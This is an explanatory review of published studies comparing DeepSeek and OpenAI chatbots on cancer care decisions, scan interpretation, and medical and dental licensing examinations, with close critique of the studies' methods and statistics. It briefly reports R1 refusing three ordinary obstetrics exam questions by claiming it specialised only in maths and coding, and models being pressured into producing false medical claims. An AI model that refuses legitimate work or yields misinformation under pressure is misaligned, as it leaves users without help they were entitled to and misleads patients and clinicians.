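| Safety | 5 | 5 | 0.285 |
| Logical coherence of the reasoning | 5 | 4 | <0.001 |
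| Handling of errors in the reasoning | 5 | 4 | <0.001 |

Each model got 14 of the 20 questions completely right. Kappa was 0.81 for the answers and 0.62 for the reasoning, so the surgeons agreed well and the other two doctors moderately. But with 20 questions and a ceiling effect, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. The safety scores also don't show how many answers could cause severe harm.

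R1's answers were more comprehensive partly because they were longer, with a median of 544 characters (roughly 90 words) against 248 for o1. The instruction asked for brevity, so a busy surgeon might reasonably have preferred o1's answers, but the comprehensiveness score doesn't measure brevity.

The reasoning scores are harder to accept. R1 got full marks for its reasoning on 15 questions and o1 on only one, yet o1 was right just as often. The doctors could read R1's full reasoning, but OpenAI hid o1's and showed only a summary written by a second model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered o1's marks. The scores therefore can't show that R1 reasons better, though its visible steps are still useful because a specialist can check them for mistakes.

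There were two questions that both models got wrong. One was about a patient whose cancer comes back after surgery and FOLFIRINOX chemotherapy. Under the guideline, doctors should change the drugs if the cancer returns within six months of the end of chemotherapy, but may use the same ones again if it returns later. Both models advised against reusing them, even though R1's answer mentioned that a late return might mean the cancer was still sensitive to the drugs.

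The other was about adagrasib, a drug for cancers with the G12C mutation in the KRAS gene. Both models answered that it was not indicated in pancreatic cancer, but the NCCN had recommended it since March 2023 for patients who had already had another treatment. A doctor who asked both models would have received the same wrong answer twice, and might have overlooked a treatment option unless they checked the current guideline.

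Asking both models would have helped on other questions. On one, o1 wrongly said that doctors could consider irreversible electroporation, which destroys tumour tissue with electrical pulses, for locally advanced disease, while R1 followed the guideline. On another, o1 was completely wrong and R1 was accurate.

R1 did worse than o1, however, in *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, which compares their treatment recommendations for a rare tumour of the digestive tract.

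### PET/CT: patients' questions and difficult cases

Before a PET/CT scan, staff inject the patient with a slightly radioactive form of sugar. The scanner then shows which tissues take up the most of it and where they are. Most cancers take up a lot, but so does inflamed tissue, and telling the two apart is one of the hard parts of reading a scan.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3*, tested the chatbots on three kinds of work at a hospital in Hebei, China. The first was answering 15 common questions from patients. For the second, they gave the chatbots 12 written scan reports, six for lung cancer and six for lymphoma, and asked them to explain each one and then answer a follow-up question about the stage, treatment or life expectancy. These first two kinds made up 39 tasks. The third was the ten difficult cases.

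The team used R1 in February 2025. GPT-5.3 did not exist then, so they used it later, but they do not give the date. They ran everything three times. Two specialists with more than ten years' experience rated the answers, and a third settled disagreements.

Both chatbots gave appropriate answers on 37 (94.9%) of the 39 tasks, which included explaining reports and answering everyday questions. The specialists rated every answer from both chatbots to the 15 everyday questions as highly or quite appropriate.

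Both chatbots got the top rating on one of these questions, "Can people with metal implants undergo PET/CT?" It can be answered correctly without details about the patient, because the answer is the same for nearly everyone. A PET/CT scanner, unlike an MRI scanner, has no strong magnet. Many hospitals also print the answer in their leaflets.

Both chatbots gave inappropriate answers to the same two questions, which asked for the stage of a patient's lung cancer (IB in one case and IIIB in the other). The study had only four questions on lung cancer staging, so each chatbot failed half of them. Duan and colleagues also noticed that both used the eighth edition of the staging rules, although a ninth had come out in 2024.

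R1 was run three times on the case of a patient with a tumour in the right lung and a bright spot in the left. Two of its answers left open whether the spot was a second cancer or a spread of the first. The third classified it as a spread, which moved the patient from stage IB to IVA. Someone who asked only once could have got either answer, and the two imply very different outlooks. Duan and colleagues report serious inconsistencies between runs on three tasks for R1 and two for GPT-5.3, though their tables show none for R1 and one for GPT-5.3.

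R1 seemed more empathetic, giving empathetic replies to 11 of the 12 follow-up questions compared with 8 for GPT-5.3, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). The blinding may also have failed. The empathetic passages quoted in the paper include R1's displayed reasoning, in which it plans how to reassure the patient. If the raters saw that text, they could probably tell which chatbot had written it.

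For the difficult cases, the team removed the original conclusions from ten reports and asked both chatbots for the most likely diagnosis and the alternatives. One patient had infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), a common viral infection that makes lymph nodes swell and can make them light up on a scan as lymphoma does. Both chatbots listed it as a possibility, but neither put it first.

Across the ten cases, each chatbot put the right diagnosis first once (10%), listed it among the alternatives six times and missed it three times. The one success was a lung cancer. Six of the ten patients had an inflammation or infection and no cancer, and neither chatbot put the right diagnosis first for any of them. Both had given acceptable answers when a patient asked whether high uptake always means a tumour, but they could not apply that general fact well enough to an individual scan.

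Duan and colleagues chose cases that their own department had at first misdiagnosed, so the doctors' first attempts scored zero by design. The chatbots also worked from the department's written findings, which left out anything the doctors had overlooked in the images. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots misread scans. A fair comparison of chatbots and doctors would need a series of ordinary cases and a group of doctors who read the same reports.

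*Performance of DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o in answering esophageal cancer-related questions* shows the same contrast to a lesser degree. Both chatbots did well on basic knowledge, but ChatGPT's answers were weakest on diagnosis and treatment. A high average score on frequently asked questions therefore poorly predicts how well a chatbot will do with a patient whose illness is hard to identify.

### Comparisons with newer models

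In studies from the second half of 2026, which test later models on decisions about individual patients, OpenAI's models tend to do better than DeepSeek's. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, gave GPT-5 Thinking and R1 the written records of 100 consecutive lung cancer patients at a Croatian hospital. Two oncologists from other hospitals scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 without knowing its source.

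GPT-5 averaged 4.90 in the first 50 cases and 4.79 in the second, while R1 averaged 4.56 and 4.54. The hospital's own team of specialists got 4.14 and 4.34. The comparison between the models and the team is less reliable, because the models' scores are averages of three separate marks and the team's is a single overall grade.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested even newer models. They used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, at two hospitals in Guangzhou. They asked 30 models, in Chinese, what to do at six stages of care, and gave each model only what doctors knew at that point. The table shows scores out of 100 for the quality of the decisions.

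| Stage of care | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Pro (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 96.7 | 87.6 | 75.6 |
| Diagnosis | 94.7 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Staging | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Treatment | 94.3 | 90.8 | 83.7 |
| Side effects | 79.3 | 83.9 | 69.2 |
| Follow-up | 82.0 | 80.5 | 62.8 |

DeepSeek trailed at most stages even though the questions were in Chinese, so its advantage in that language on prostate radiotherapy does not extend to every task. Another language model, made by OpenAI, marked the answers and might have favoured models from the same company. Three doctors checked a sample and agreed with its marking on 80% of the criteria, close to the 84% on which they agreed with one another.

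The high diagnosis scores are consistent with the PET/CT result, because in most of these cases the model had a pathologist's report and had to draw the right conclusion from it. Duan and colleagues had withheld that information.

Staging was hard for all three models, as it had been in the PET/CT study. They misjudged how far tumours had grown, counted harmless lymph nodes as cancerous and used the wrong rules to combine the findings. The benchmark appears to follow the ninth edition of the staging rules for this cancer, which moved the most advanced tumours that have not spread to distant organs from stage IV to stage III. A model that had mostly learned the eighth edition would lose marks because of this change, even if it made no other mistakes.

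Shared errors also remain a problem. In May 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 2,005 cancer treatment decisions for *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. Of these, 1,586 came from NCCN guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer patients. GPT-5.5 got 30.2% of the guideline questions right and V4 Pro 27.7%. GPT-5.5 recommended action before it had the necessary information on 20.6% of guideline questions, against 4.2% to 7.7% for V4 Pro and the six other cautious models.

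All nine models were wrong on 42.1% of the questions. The colorectal cases inflate that figure, because the "right" answer there was whatever the patient's doctor had done, and doctors tend to publish unusual cases. On the guideline questions alone, the figure was 35.7%. If the models' errors were unrelated, all nine would be expected to fail on only about 4% of questions, given their individual scores.

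The marking was strict. A program compared each answer with the key, and all nine models earned partial credit on more than half of the questions that none of them solved. Errors in the key could also have made every model fail, but when two oncologists reviewed 80 of the unsolved questions, they both judged the key wrong on only two.

The best single model solved 34.2% of the questions, the best three together 50.7% and all nine together 57.9%. Reaching that last figure would require always knowing which of the nine answers to pick. The models did fairly well at choosing between treatments within one part of a guideline, where all nine failed on only 21.7% of the questions. They did worst when they had to recognise that a patient now belonged in a different part, as when breast cancer spreads to the brain, and all nine failed on 77.2% of those questions.

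## Medical examinations in Chinese, English and German

Licensing examinations are easier for a chatbot than decisions about individual cancer patients, because each question comes with a short list of answers. DeepSeek's R1 scored above 90% on most of these examinations in Chinese, English and German. OpenAI's models usually scored about as well in English and German, but 5 to 25 points lower in Chinese. The size of that gap depended heavily on who ran the test.

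### The Chinese licensing examination

Doctors in China must pass the National Medical Licensing Examination. Its written part has 600 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and the pass mark is 360. In February 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave the 2021 written exam to five models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and to two other Chinese models for comparison (*Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, 2025). They entered the questions in Chinese on the developers' websites and opened a new chat for each question or set of linked questions.

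| Model | Maker | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 573 of 597 | 96.0% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | Baidu | 572 of 600 | 95.3% |
| V3 | DeepSeek | 558 of 600 | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 555 of 600 | 92.5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 455 of 600 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 452 of 600 | 75.3% |
| o1 pro | OpenAI | 450 of 600 | 75.0% |

All seven models passed. ERNIE and Qwen beat OpenAI's models by about as much as DeepSeek's did, so the advantage on this exam is not unique to DeepSeek. Reasoning also explains little of it, since V3, which answers directly, scored only three points below R1, and both did as well on plain knowledge questions as on patient cases.

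In their discussion, Wang and colleagues give other counts, in a sentence that reads as if R1 had scored 558 out of 600 and V3 212 out of 222. The 558 is V3's score on the whole exam, and the 212 is R1's score on the "A1" questions, which test basic knowledge without a patient case. The exam has 225 A1 questions, but R1 refused three, all on obstetrics and gynaecology, replying that it specialised in mathematics, coding and logic, which left 222. V3 answered all 600 questions.

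The mix-up probably happened because two fractions give the same percentage. R1's 573 right answers are 95.5% of all 600 questions, and 212 out of 222 is also 95.5%. In the discussion, R1's lead over V3 is 2.5 points, which fits 95.5 minus 93.0. An earlier draft seems to have counted the three refusals as errors, and someone later seems to have attached the wrong fraction to the 95.5%.

To test the effect of language, the team translated the exam into English and gave it to GPT-4o again. The number of questions it answered correctly rose from 452 to 501. R1's lead shrank from about 21 points to 12.5, so the language of the questions accounts for roughly two fifths of the original gap.

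Some of the rest may come from familiarity with the answers Chinese examiners expect. R1's displayed reasoning often cited textbooks from the People's Medical Publishing House, which the examination board treats as the authority on disputed points. The exam paper also had 51 questions on tuberculosis, which is about 13 times as common in China as in the United States. The team did not test DeepSeek's models in English, so it is unclear whether the models' scores would have dropped, as V4-Pro's did on the radiotherapy questions.

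OpenAI's three models also missed largely the same questions. The published agreement figures imply that o1 pro got 150 questions wrong and o3-mini 145, with 123 in common. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 36. Checking o1 pro's answers with o3-mini would have given the right answer to only 27 of the 150 questions o1 pro missed. GPT-4o was a more useful check on R1, because it correctly answered 12 of the 24 questions R1 got wrong.

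### Other tests of the same examination

Later studies of the licensing examination put DeepSeek lower or ChatGPT higher.

| Examination paper | When tested | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | February 2025 | R1 96.0%, V3 93.0% | 75.0% to 75.8% (three models) |
| 2021 | May 2025 or later | R1 85.5%, V3 85.2% | Not tested |
| 2024 | March 2025 | R1 92.0% | GPT-4o 87.2% |
| 2024 | February 2026 | V3.2 91.0% | GPT-5.2 89.3% |
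| 2025 | February 2026 | V3.2 94.7% | GPT-5.2 89.3% |

The second row comes from *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination*, by Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026). They tested updated versions of R1 and V3 on 11,400 questions from nineteen years of exam papers, and the two scored almost the same (91.2% and 91.1%). On the 2021 exam, however, the updated R1 scored ten points lower than the older R1 had.

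Chance is an unlikely reason, because three trial runs on one year's paper scored within a point of one another. The method may matter more. Liao and colleagues uploaded files of 150 questions at a time, so the model had to answer a whole unit at once. Their answer key could also contain mistakes, since they bought the questions from commercial exam-preparation companies. Both models scored 115 out of 150 on the first unit of the 2021 paper, their lowest score on any unit in any year.

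R1 averaged 93.6% on the exam papers from 2004 to 2013 and 88.6% on those from 2014 to 2022. Older questions have had longer to spread across revision websites, so R1 may have partly memorised them. The examination may also have become harder.

Memorization cannot explain all of these results, though. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026), the source of the table's last three rows, gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3.2's training text. With web search switched off, V3.2 scored 91.0% on the August 2024 exam paper and 94.7% on the August 2025 one. Neither company's newer model did significantly better than its predecessor on the 2024 exam paper.

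The ChatGPT scores are harder to reconcile. GPT-4o scored 75.3% on the 2021 paper and, a month later, 87.2% on the 2024 paper. An easier paper alone does not explain the rise, because R1's score fell from 96% to 92%. *Multiple Large Language Models' Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination* reports a lower average for DeepSeek of 454.8 points out of 600, or 76%, on the papers from 2018 to 2024. DeepSeek's accuracy on the examination therefore ranges from 76% to 96%, depending on the study.

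### Professional examinations and health law

Licensed doctors in China take a separate examination for promotion to the intermediate grade. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT 4o, and ChatGPT o1*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the four models on 398 questions for heart specialists from a book of practice papers. On the 300 questions with a single right answer, R1 scored 93.7%, V3 93.0%, GPT-4o 73.3% and o1 69.0%.

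Xue and colleagues used DeepSeek's models through the API of SiliconFlow, a cloud company, and ChatGPT's through the ordinary chat page. The API let them set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and they chose 0.7. On the chat page, OpenAI sets the temperature and adds its own standing instructions. They acknowledge that this difference could have biased the comparison, and they limit their conclusion to the conditions they used.

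A study of the nursing version of this examination suggests that the access route is not the main cause of the gap. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek and ChatGPT*, ran R1 and GPT-4o with the same settings, including a temperature of 0, and asked for only the letter of the answer. R1 got 88.5% of 400 questions right and GPT-4o 67.9%, a gap about as wide as in the heart examination.

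They also asked each model every question five times. GPT-4o gave the same answer at least four times on 96.5% of the questions, but that answer was right for only 66.7% of all questions. On about 30%, it repeated the same mistake, so asking again would not have revealed the error. R1 was this consistent on fewer questions (88.5%), but its repeated answers were nearly always right (84.0% of all questions).

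In the heart specialists' examination, DeepSeek's models led ChatGPT's by the most on infectious diseases, where practice differs most between countries because advice depends on which infections are common locally. R1 got 30 of the 31 questions right and GPT-4o got 17. On the 100 questions about heart disease, which is treated in much the same way around the world, DeepSeek's two models got 93 and 94 right and the two ChatGPT models got 82 and 83. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

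Local knowledge matters most in health law. How quickly a hospital must report a case of cholera, for instance, depends on the country, so a model can't work out the answer from medical facts alone. In *Performance of ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the health law related questions*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave both models, through their APIs, 400 health-law questions from the official guidebook to the Chinese licensing examination. R1 got 93.5% right and o1 79.5%. R1 led on malpractice, infectious disease control and the regulation of medicines, but the two were level on blood donation and on maternal and child health law.

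### Questions in English

Tordjman, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed comparison in English, *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks*, in *Nature Medicine*. They tested R1, o1 and Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on written patient cases from two collections, one of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models also summarised scan reports and classified tumours under RECIST, a set of rules for judging from scan measurements whether a cancer is growing or shrinking.

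| Task | R1 | o1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing questions | 92% | 95% | 0.04 |
| *New England Journal* cases | 57% | 55% | 0.76 |
| Médicilline cases | 74% | 76% | 0.06 |
| Tumour classification | 74% | 81% | 0.10 |
| Reasoning steps (average rating) | 3.61 | 3.22 | 0.005 |
| Summaries of scan reports (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.8 | <0.001 |

Llama got 83% of the licensing questions right, well behind both R1 and o1. Neither R1 nor o1 was clearly ahead on every task. R1 got higher marks for its reasoning, but that comparison may have the same flaw as the pancreatic cancer study, since OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Summarizing scan reports is probably closer to what a hospital would use a chatbot for, and o1 did better at it.

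*A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a very different result with 321 official sample questions. R1 scored 92.5%, almost exactly what Tordjman and colleagues had found. V3 scored 82.2%, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1 pro all scored 78.8%, with 253 right answers each. The o1 pro score is hard to explain, because o1 pro is a more powerful version of o1, which scored 16 points higher on the same kind of question. GPT-4o had scored 90.4% on US licensing questions in an earlier study.

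Several of Zhou and colleagues also worked on the first Chinese licensing study, in which three quite different OpenAI models also had nearly the same low score. The accounts they used may sometimes have been given a weaker model than the one selected, though this cannot be confirmed from the published results. Zhou and colleagues also report a temperature setting for ChatGPT, although they used its website, which does not let users choose one.

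They argue that R1 reasons better about ambiguous cases because, on the 64 questions where it and o1 pro gave different answers, R1 was right on 53 (82.8%) and o1 pro on 9 (14.1%). But two different answers cannot both be right, so o1 pro could only have been right on the 11 questions that R1 got wrong, and it was right on 9 of them. The subset mainly shows that o1 pro had the lower total score.

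DeepSeek had a smaller lead in *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*. It scored 89%, 93% and 84% on the three steps of the examination, and ChatGPT scored 87%, 85% and 80%.

ChatGPT scored higher than DeepSeek on an orthopaedic test at a medical school in Thailand. *Comparing ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Assessment of Multiple-Choice Questions* (Anusitviwat, Suwannaphisit and colleagues, 2025) used 209 questions that the school's own teachers had written. GPT-4o got 80.4% right and DeepSeek-V3 74.2% (p = 0.04). With their reasoning functions switched on, ChatGPT scored 84.7% and DeepSeek 80.4%, and the difference was no longer significant. The paper does not specify whether the questions were in English or Thai, so it is uncertain evidence of how accurate the models are in English.

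The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for ChatGPT's lead and names the chi-square test, which treats the two models' answers as separate samples and would give 0.13 on these totals. The p-values for individual topics fit a paired test, which suits the data better. They imply that only one model was right on about 40 questions, and that ChatGPT was right on roughly two thirds of those. An exact calculation on that split gives a p-value just above 0.05, so the statistical significance of ChatGPT's lead is borderline.

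Both chatbots scored lower on the school's own questions than on most licensing examinations. A school's question bank is less likely to be on the web than a national examination, so the models had probably been trained on fewer of these questions.

Results in single specialties vary even more. Meyer, Karay and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, cite an ophthalmology test on which o1 pro scored 83.4% and R1 72.5%, and a set of paediatric questions on which R1 scored 98% and the older GPT-4 82.7%. The review by Zhang and colleagues includes a small test on diagnosing corneal diseases, on which GPT-4o scored 80% and R1 65%. R1's 92% on general licensing questions is therefore a poor guide to its score in a single specialty.

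### A German test prompted by privacy

German hospitals are wary of sending patients' data to a company's servers, so Meyer and colleagues wanted to know whether DeepSeek, which a hospital can run itself, was as accurate as the leading online chatbots. They tested the chatbots on the 200 questions of the October 2024 Progress Test, which about 12,000 medical students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland take to track their progress.

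R1 got 96% right, Google's Gemini 94% and o3-mini 92.5%. The differences were not significant, and R1 answered seven more questions correctly than o3-mini. Students averaged 35%, but they were at every stage of their studies. Neither DeepSeek nor ChatGPT seems to have done much worse in German. This fits the view that ChatGPT's trouble with the Chinese exam papers had a good deal to do with Chinese medicine and its textbooks.

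The team typed the questions into the public websites of all three chatbots, so R1 ran on DeepSeek's own servers, not on a local installation. Web search was on, which a hospital would probably switch off or restrict. The result shows that R1 can answer German examination questions, but a hospital would still need to test the copy it installed.

One question described a patient with morning stiffness and enlarged finger joints but no redness or swelling. R1 and o3-mini both answered osteoarthritis, which was not among the options, and were marked wrong because the expected answer was rheumatoid arthritis. Enlarged end joints without inflammation are more typical of osteoarthritis, so a rheumatologist might well have agreed with the chatbots.

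In September 2025 the team tried to repeat part of the test, but the original model versions were no longer on the websites. They put 20 of the questions to the newer models, and each got 19 right. DeepSeek's V3.2 made a mistake that only o3-mini had made in the spring.

### What running DeepSeek locally requires

DeepSeek published most of R1's 671 billion weights at one byte each, so they take up about 670 gigabytes of memory, not counting what the model needs to process a patient's notes. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a graphics card made for data centres, has 80, so the weights would fill more than eight of them.

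R1 uses only a small share of its weights for each word, which saves computing time. It doesn't save memory, because the share changes from word to word and all the weights have to stay loaded. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the total to about 335 gigabytes, at some risk to accuracy. In practice, a hospital needs a server with eight large graphics cards or several linked machines, which a big university hospital can afford but a family doctor can't.

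This is why people usually run one of the distilled copies on their own machines. DeepSeek released six with R1, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and built them on smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

A distilled copy learns R1's way of working through a problem, but not all of R1's facts. A model stores facts in its weights, and one with 8 billion weights can store far fewer rare facts than one with 671 billion. Copies of similar size may also differ on Chinese questions depending on the model they were built from, because Meta's Llama was trained on less Chinese text than Alibaba's Qwen. A copy should lose the least accuracy when the question contains the facts and the model only has to combine them, and the most on subjects like health law, where the answer depends on recalling one particular rule.

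The R1 scores in the table for the Chinese examination and those from the German test come from the full model on DeepSeek's website. They are weak evidence of how accurate a copy that fits on one workstation would be.

### How Chinese hospitals introduced DeepSeek

Many Chinese hospitals started using DeepSeek without waiting for such evidence. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals in May and June 2025 and found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 of them. The first started on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release, and 37 were in place within a month.

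At least 37 of the 58 systems (64%) were private installations, and the hospitals did not disclose how the rest were set up. The hospitals named the version for only 26 systems, and it was always R1. The review does not separate full models from distilled ones. The hospitals mostly wanted help with diagnosis (60%), medical records (50%), appointments (48%) and treatment recommendations (40%).

Only 21 of the 58 announcements (36%) mentioned a test before use, and 13 gave a result. None described the test cases or how the answers were marked. Five mentioned a risk.

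| Task | Accuracy in hospital announcements | Accuracy in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90% to 100% | 62.0% to 88.9% |
| Treatment recommendations | 85% to 95% | 63.9% to 87.0% |

The diagnostic figures for studies in the table come from comparing the models' answers with a known correct answer. When doctors marked the answers instead, the figures ranged from 75.5% to 92.5%. Hospitals may have tested DeepSeek on easier cases or announced only their good results. Their figures could also be accurate for the narrow tasks they describe, since none of the 27 studies in the review tested a system that a hospital had installed. Outsiders would need to see the test cases to judge.

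The review covers announcements, so it may miss tests that hospitals ran but did not publish. Doctors also may not use DeepSeek much even where it is installed.

### Real hospital records

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek and GPT models on anonymised patient records from ten Chinese hospitals. The team translated the records into English and gave seven versions of the chatbots the notes doctors write when they admit a patient. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the tests took place in February and March 2025. This team also used DeepSeek's website, not a local installation.

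DeepSeek's R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot did best, each giving a fully correct diagnosis for 30 of 47 patients (64%). The other five versions scored between 45% and 60%, and the differences were not significant. The top two were also close on 600 questions about discharge summaries, where GPT-4o got 92.5% right and R1 got 90.8%. All seven versions could be prompted to produce false medical claims, and DeepSeek's models did so more readily under deliberate pressure than the best-protected GPT version.

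Most of the flawed answers were incomplete or went beyond what the notes supported, and few were completely wrong. For a patient with heart failure and high blood pressure, one model identified only the heart failure. For a benign ovarian tumour, another named a specific type that the notes did not support.

### Why examination scores say little about answering a patient

R1 and o1 scored 92% and 95% on US licensing questions, but 57% and 55% on the *New England Journal* cases in the same study. Xue and colleagues cite figures from that study of 36% for R1 and 32% for o1 on cases without answer options. When a model is given options, it can reach the right answer by ruling out the others, even if it could not have thought of that answer unaided.

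Accuracy also depends on how many options are correct, as it did in the bone tumour study. The heart specialists' examination ended with 98 questions that could have several correct answers, each worth one point, with partial credit. DeepSeek's two models each scored about 64 of the 98 points, and ChatGPT's scored 46 to 48. DeepSeek's models had answered 93% of the single-answer questions correctly.

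Examination scores also count every mistake equally, whether it concerns a point of biochemistry or what to do in an emergency. Wang, Qin and Wu had two senior doctors judge the models' wrong answers on the 2025 Chinese licensing examination. The doctors rated 15 of V3.2's 32 errors and 38 of GPT-5.2's 64 as high-risk. Their definition was broad and included errors about children, pregnant women and elderly people, so a high-risk error was not necessarily dangerous advice.

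*An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities* compared DeepSeek's answers to the families of intensive-care patients with clinicians' answers. The median rating for medical accuracy was 3.5 out of 5 for DeepSeek and 3.0 for the clinicians, but the difference was not significant. DeepSeek did better on completeness and on clarity and empathy, which multiple-choice licensing examinations don't measure.

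Examination writers have also done much of the doctor's work already, by selecting the patient's age, relevant symptoms and test results and leaving out nearly everything else. Someone who types "my chest feels tight" may not mention that one leg has been swollen since a long flight, because they do not know that a clot in the leg can travel to the lungs. A doctor would ask about this. A chatbot that gets 96% on the licensing examination has shown that it can use such a detail when the question includes it, but the examination does not test whether the chatbot would ask for it.

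## Dentistry in Turkish, English and Chinese

On dental examination questions in Turkish and Chinese, DeepSeek usually did as well as ChatGPT or better, while ChatGPT led on the one large set of questions in English. When researchers asked the same questions in Turkish and in English, the language made little difference, and the type of question mattered much more. The chatbot that dentists rated highest for patients' questions did not score highest in the examination.

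### Root canal questions from a Turkish examination

Turkish dentists who want to specialise sit a national examination, the DUS. About one in eight of its clinical questions is on endodontics, the branch of dentistry that treats the soft tissue inside the tooth, mostly by root canal treatment. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT, Gemini, and Deepseek on endodontic exam questions* (Gürsu Şahin, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 on 130 of these questions between 31 January and 2 February 2025.

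The chatbots were given each question in a new chat, once in Turkish and once in English, and were asked to choose an option and explain why. Gürsu Şahin translated the questions into English, matched the terms to a standard dental vocabulary and had a medical translator review the translation. The paper does not mention a translation back into Turkish.

In 100 of the questions, one of five statements is correct. The other 30 are combination questions, which list several statements and offer combinations of them as answers, such as "I and III".

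| Chatbot | Language | All 130 | Single statement (100) | Combination (30) | Right answers with a faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | Turkish | 57.7% | 63% | 40% | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4 | English | 64.6% | 74% | 33% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Turkish | 67.7% | 77% | 37% | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | English | 69.2% | 77% | 43% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Turkish | 69.2% | 79% | 37% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | English | 70.8% | 77% | 50% | 4 |

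All three chatbots did slightly better in English than in Turkish, but none of the differences was significant. ChatGPT got nine more questions right in English, and the other two got two more each.

The chatbots differed significantly only in Turkish, where both DeepSeek (p = 0.043) and Gemini (p = 0.009) beat ChatGPT. The first p-value implies that DeepSeek was right on 24 questions that ChatGPT got wrong, and ChatGPT was right on 11 that DeepSeek got wrong. But comparing three chatbots in pairs in two languages takes six tests, which lowers the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0083, and neither result meets it. ChatGPT's weakness in Turkish is therefore likely but not certain. It is also unclear which model "ChatGPT-4" was, because in early 2025 free accounts had a limited number of messages with GPT-4o and were then switched to the smaller GPT-4o mini.

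The format of the question had a far larger effect than the language. Scores on combination questions ranged from 33% to 50%, while guessing would give 20%. These questions are hard because the model has to judge every statement correctly. If a model judges each of three statements correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it gets all three right 61% of the time (0.85³). The answer options make the task somewhat easier, since a model that is sure of one statement can rule out several combinations.

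### Checking the explanations

Gürsu Şahin also had two experienced endodontists check the explanations against textbooks. They counted an explanation as wrong if it was misleading, inaccurate or incomplete.

Across the three chatbots and two languages, 519 of the 780 answers were right, and 18 of those (3.5%) came with a faulty explanation. Gemini gave nine of the 18, ChatGPT five and DeepSeek four. Correct answers rarely came with faulty explanations, although Gürsu Şahin writes in the paper's discussion that they "often" did.

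The 261 wrong answers are a bigger problem. The endodontists did not mark the explanations for these separately, but an argument for a wrong option nearly always contains a mistake. Together with the 18 faulty explanations, this means that 36% of the answers could have taught a student something false. A student with the official answer key can discard the wrong answers and will then rarely meet a bad explanation, but patients have no key to check against.

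The two endodontists judged the explanations together, so there is no measure of how often they agreed, and the paper does not report whether they knew which chatbot had written each one. They also put incomplete and misleading explanations in one category, so it is unclear how many of the 18 were misleading.

### Newer models on the same examination

Two teams tested newer models on the Turkish questions in the autumn of 2025, but neither tested them in English. *A comparative analysis of the performance of leading large language models* (Başkan, Başkan and Koç, 2026) used the 127 valid endodontics questions from 2012 to 2021. *Accuracy of large language models in the Turkish dental specialization examination (DUS)* (Karaaslan, Yilan and Tirimoğulları, 2026) used 1,027 questions from all eight clinical fields, including 127 on endodontics.

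| Model | Endodontics, 15 October 2025 | Endodontics, October to November 2025 | All fields, October to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 79.5% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.7% | 79.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 77.2% | 82.1% |

The first column comes from Başkan and colleagues. The other two come from Karaaslan and colleagues, who identify their DeepSeek model as V3.2-Exp. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were about equal in both tests.

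GPT-4o scored 16 points higher in one test than in the other, a difference of 20 questions, although both teams used the official Turkish questions within a few weeks of each other. Only five of the endodontics questions had images, so images can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Karaaslan and colleagues opened a new session for every question, while Başkan and colleagues describe a single session for each model. If that means one long chat, earlier questions may have interfered with later ones. Karaaslan and colleagues cite a test on false teeth and crowns in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 were less accurate on knowledge questions asked in blocks. But GPT-5 scored almost the same in both endodontics tests, so this can explain at most part of the difference.

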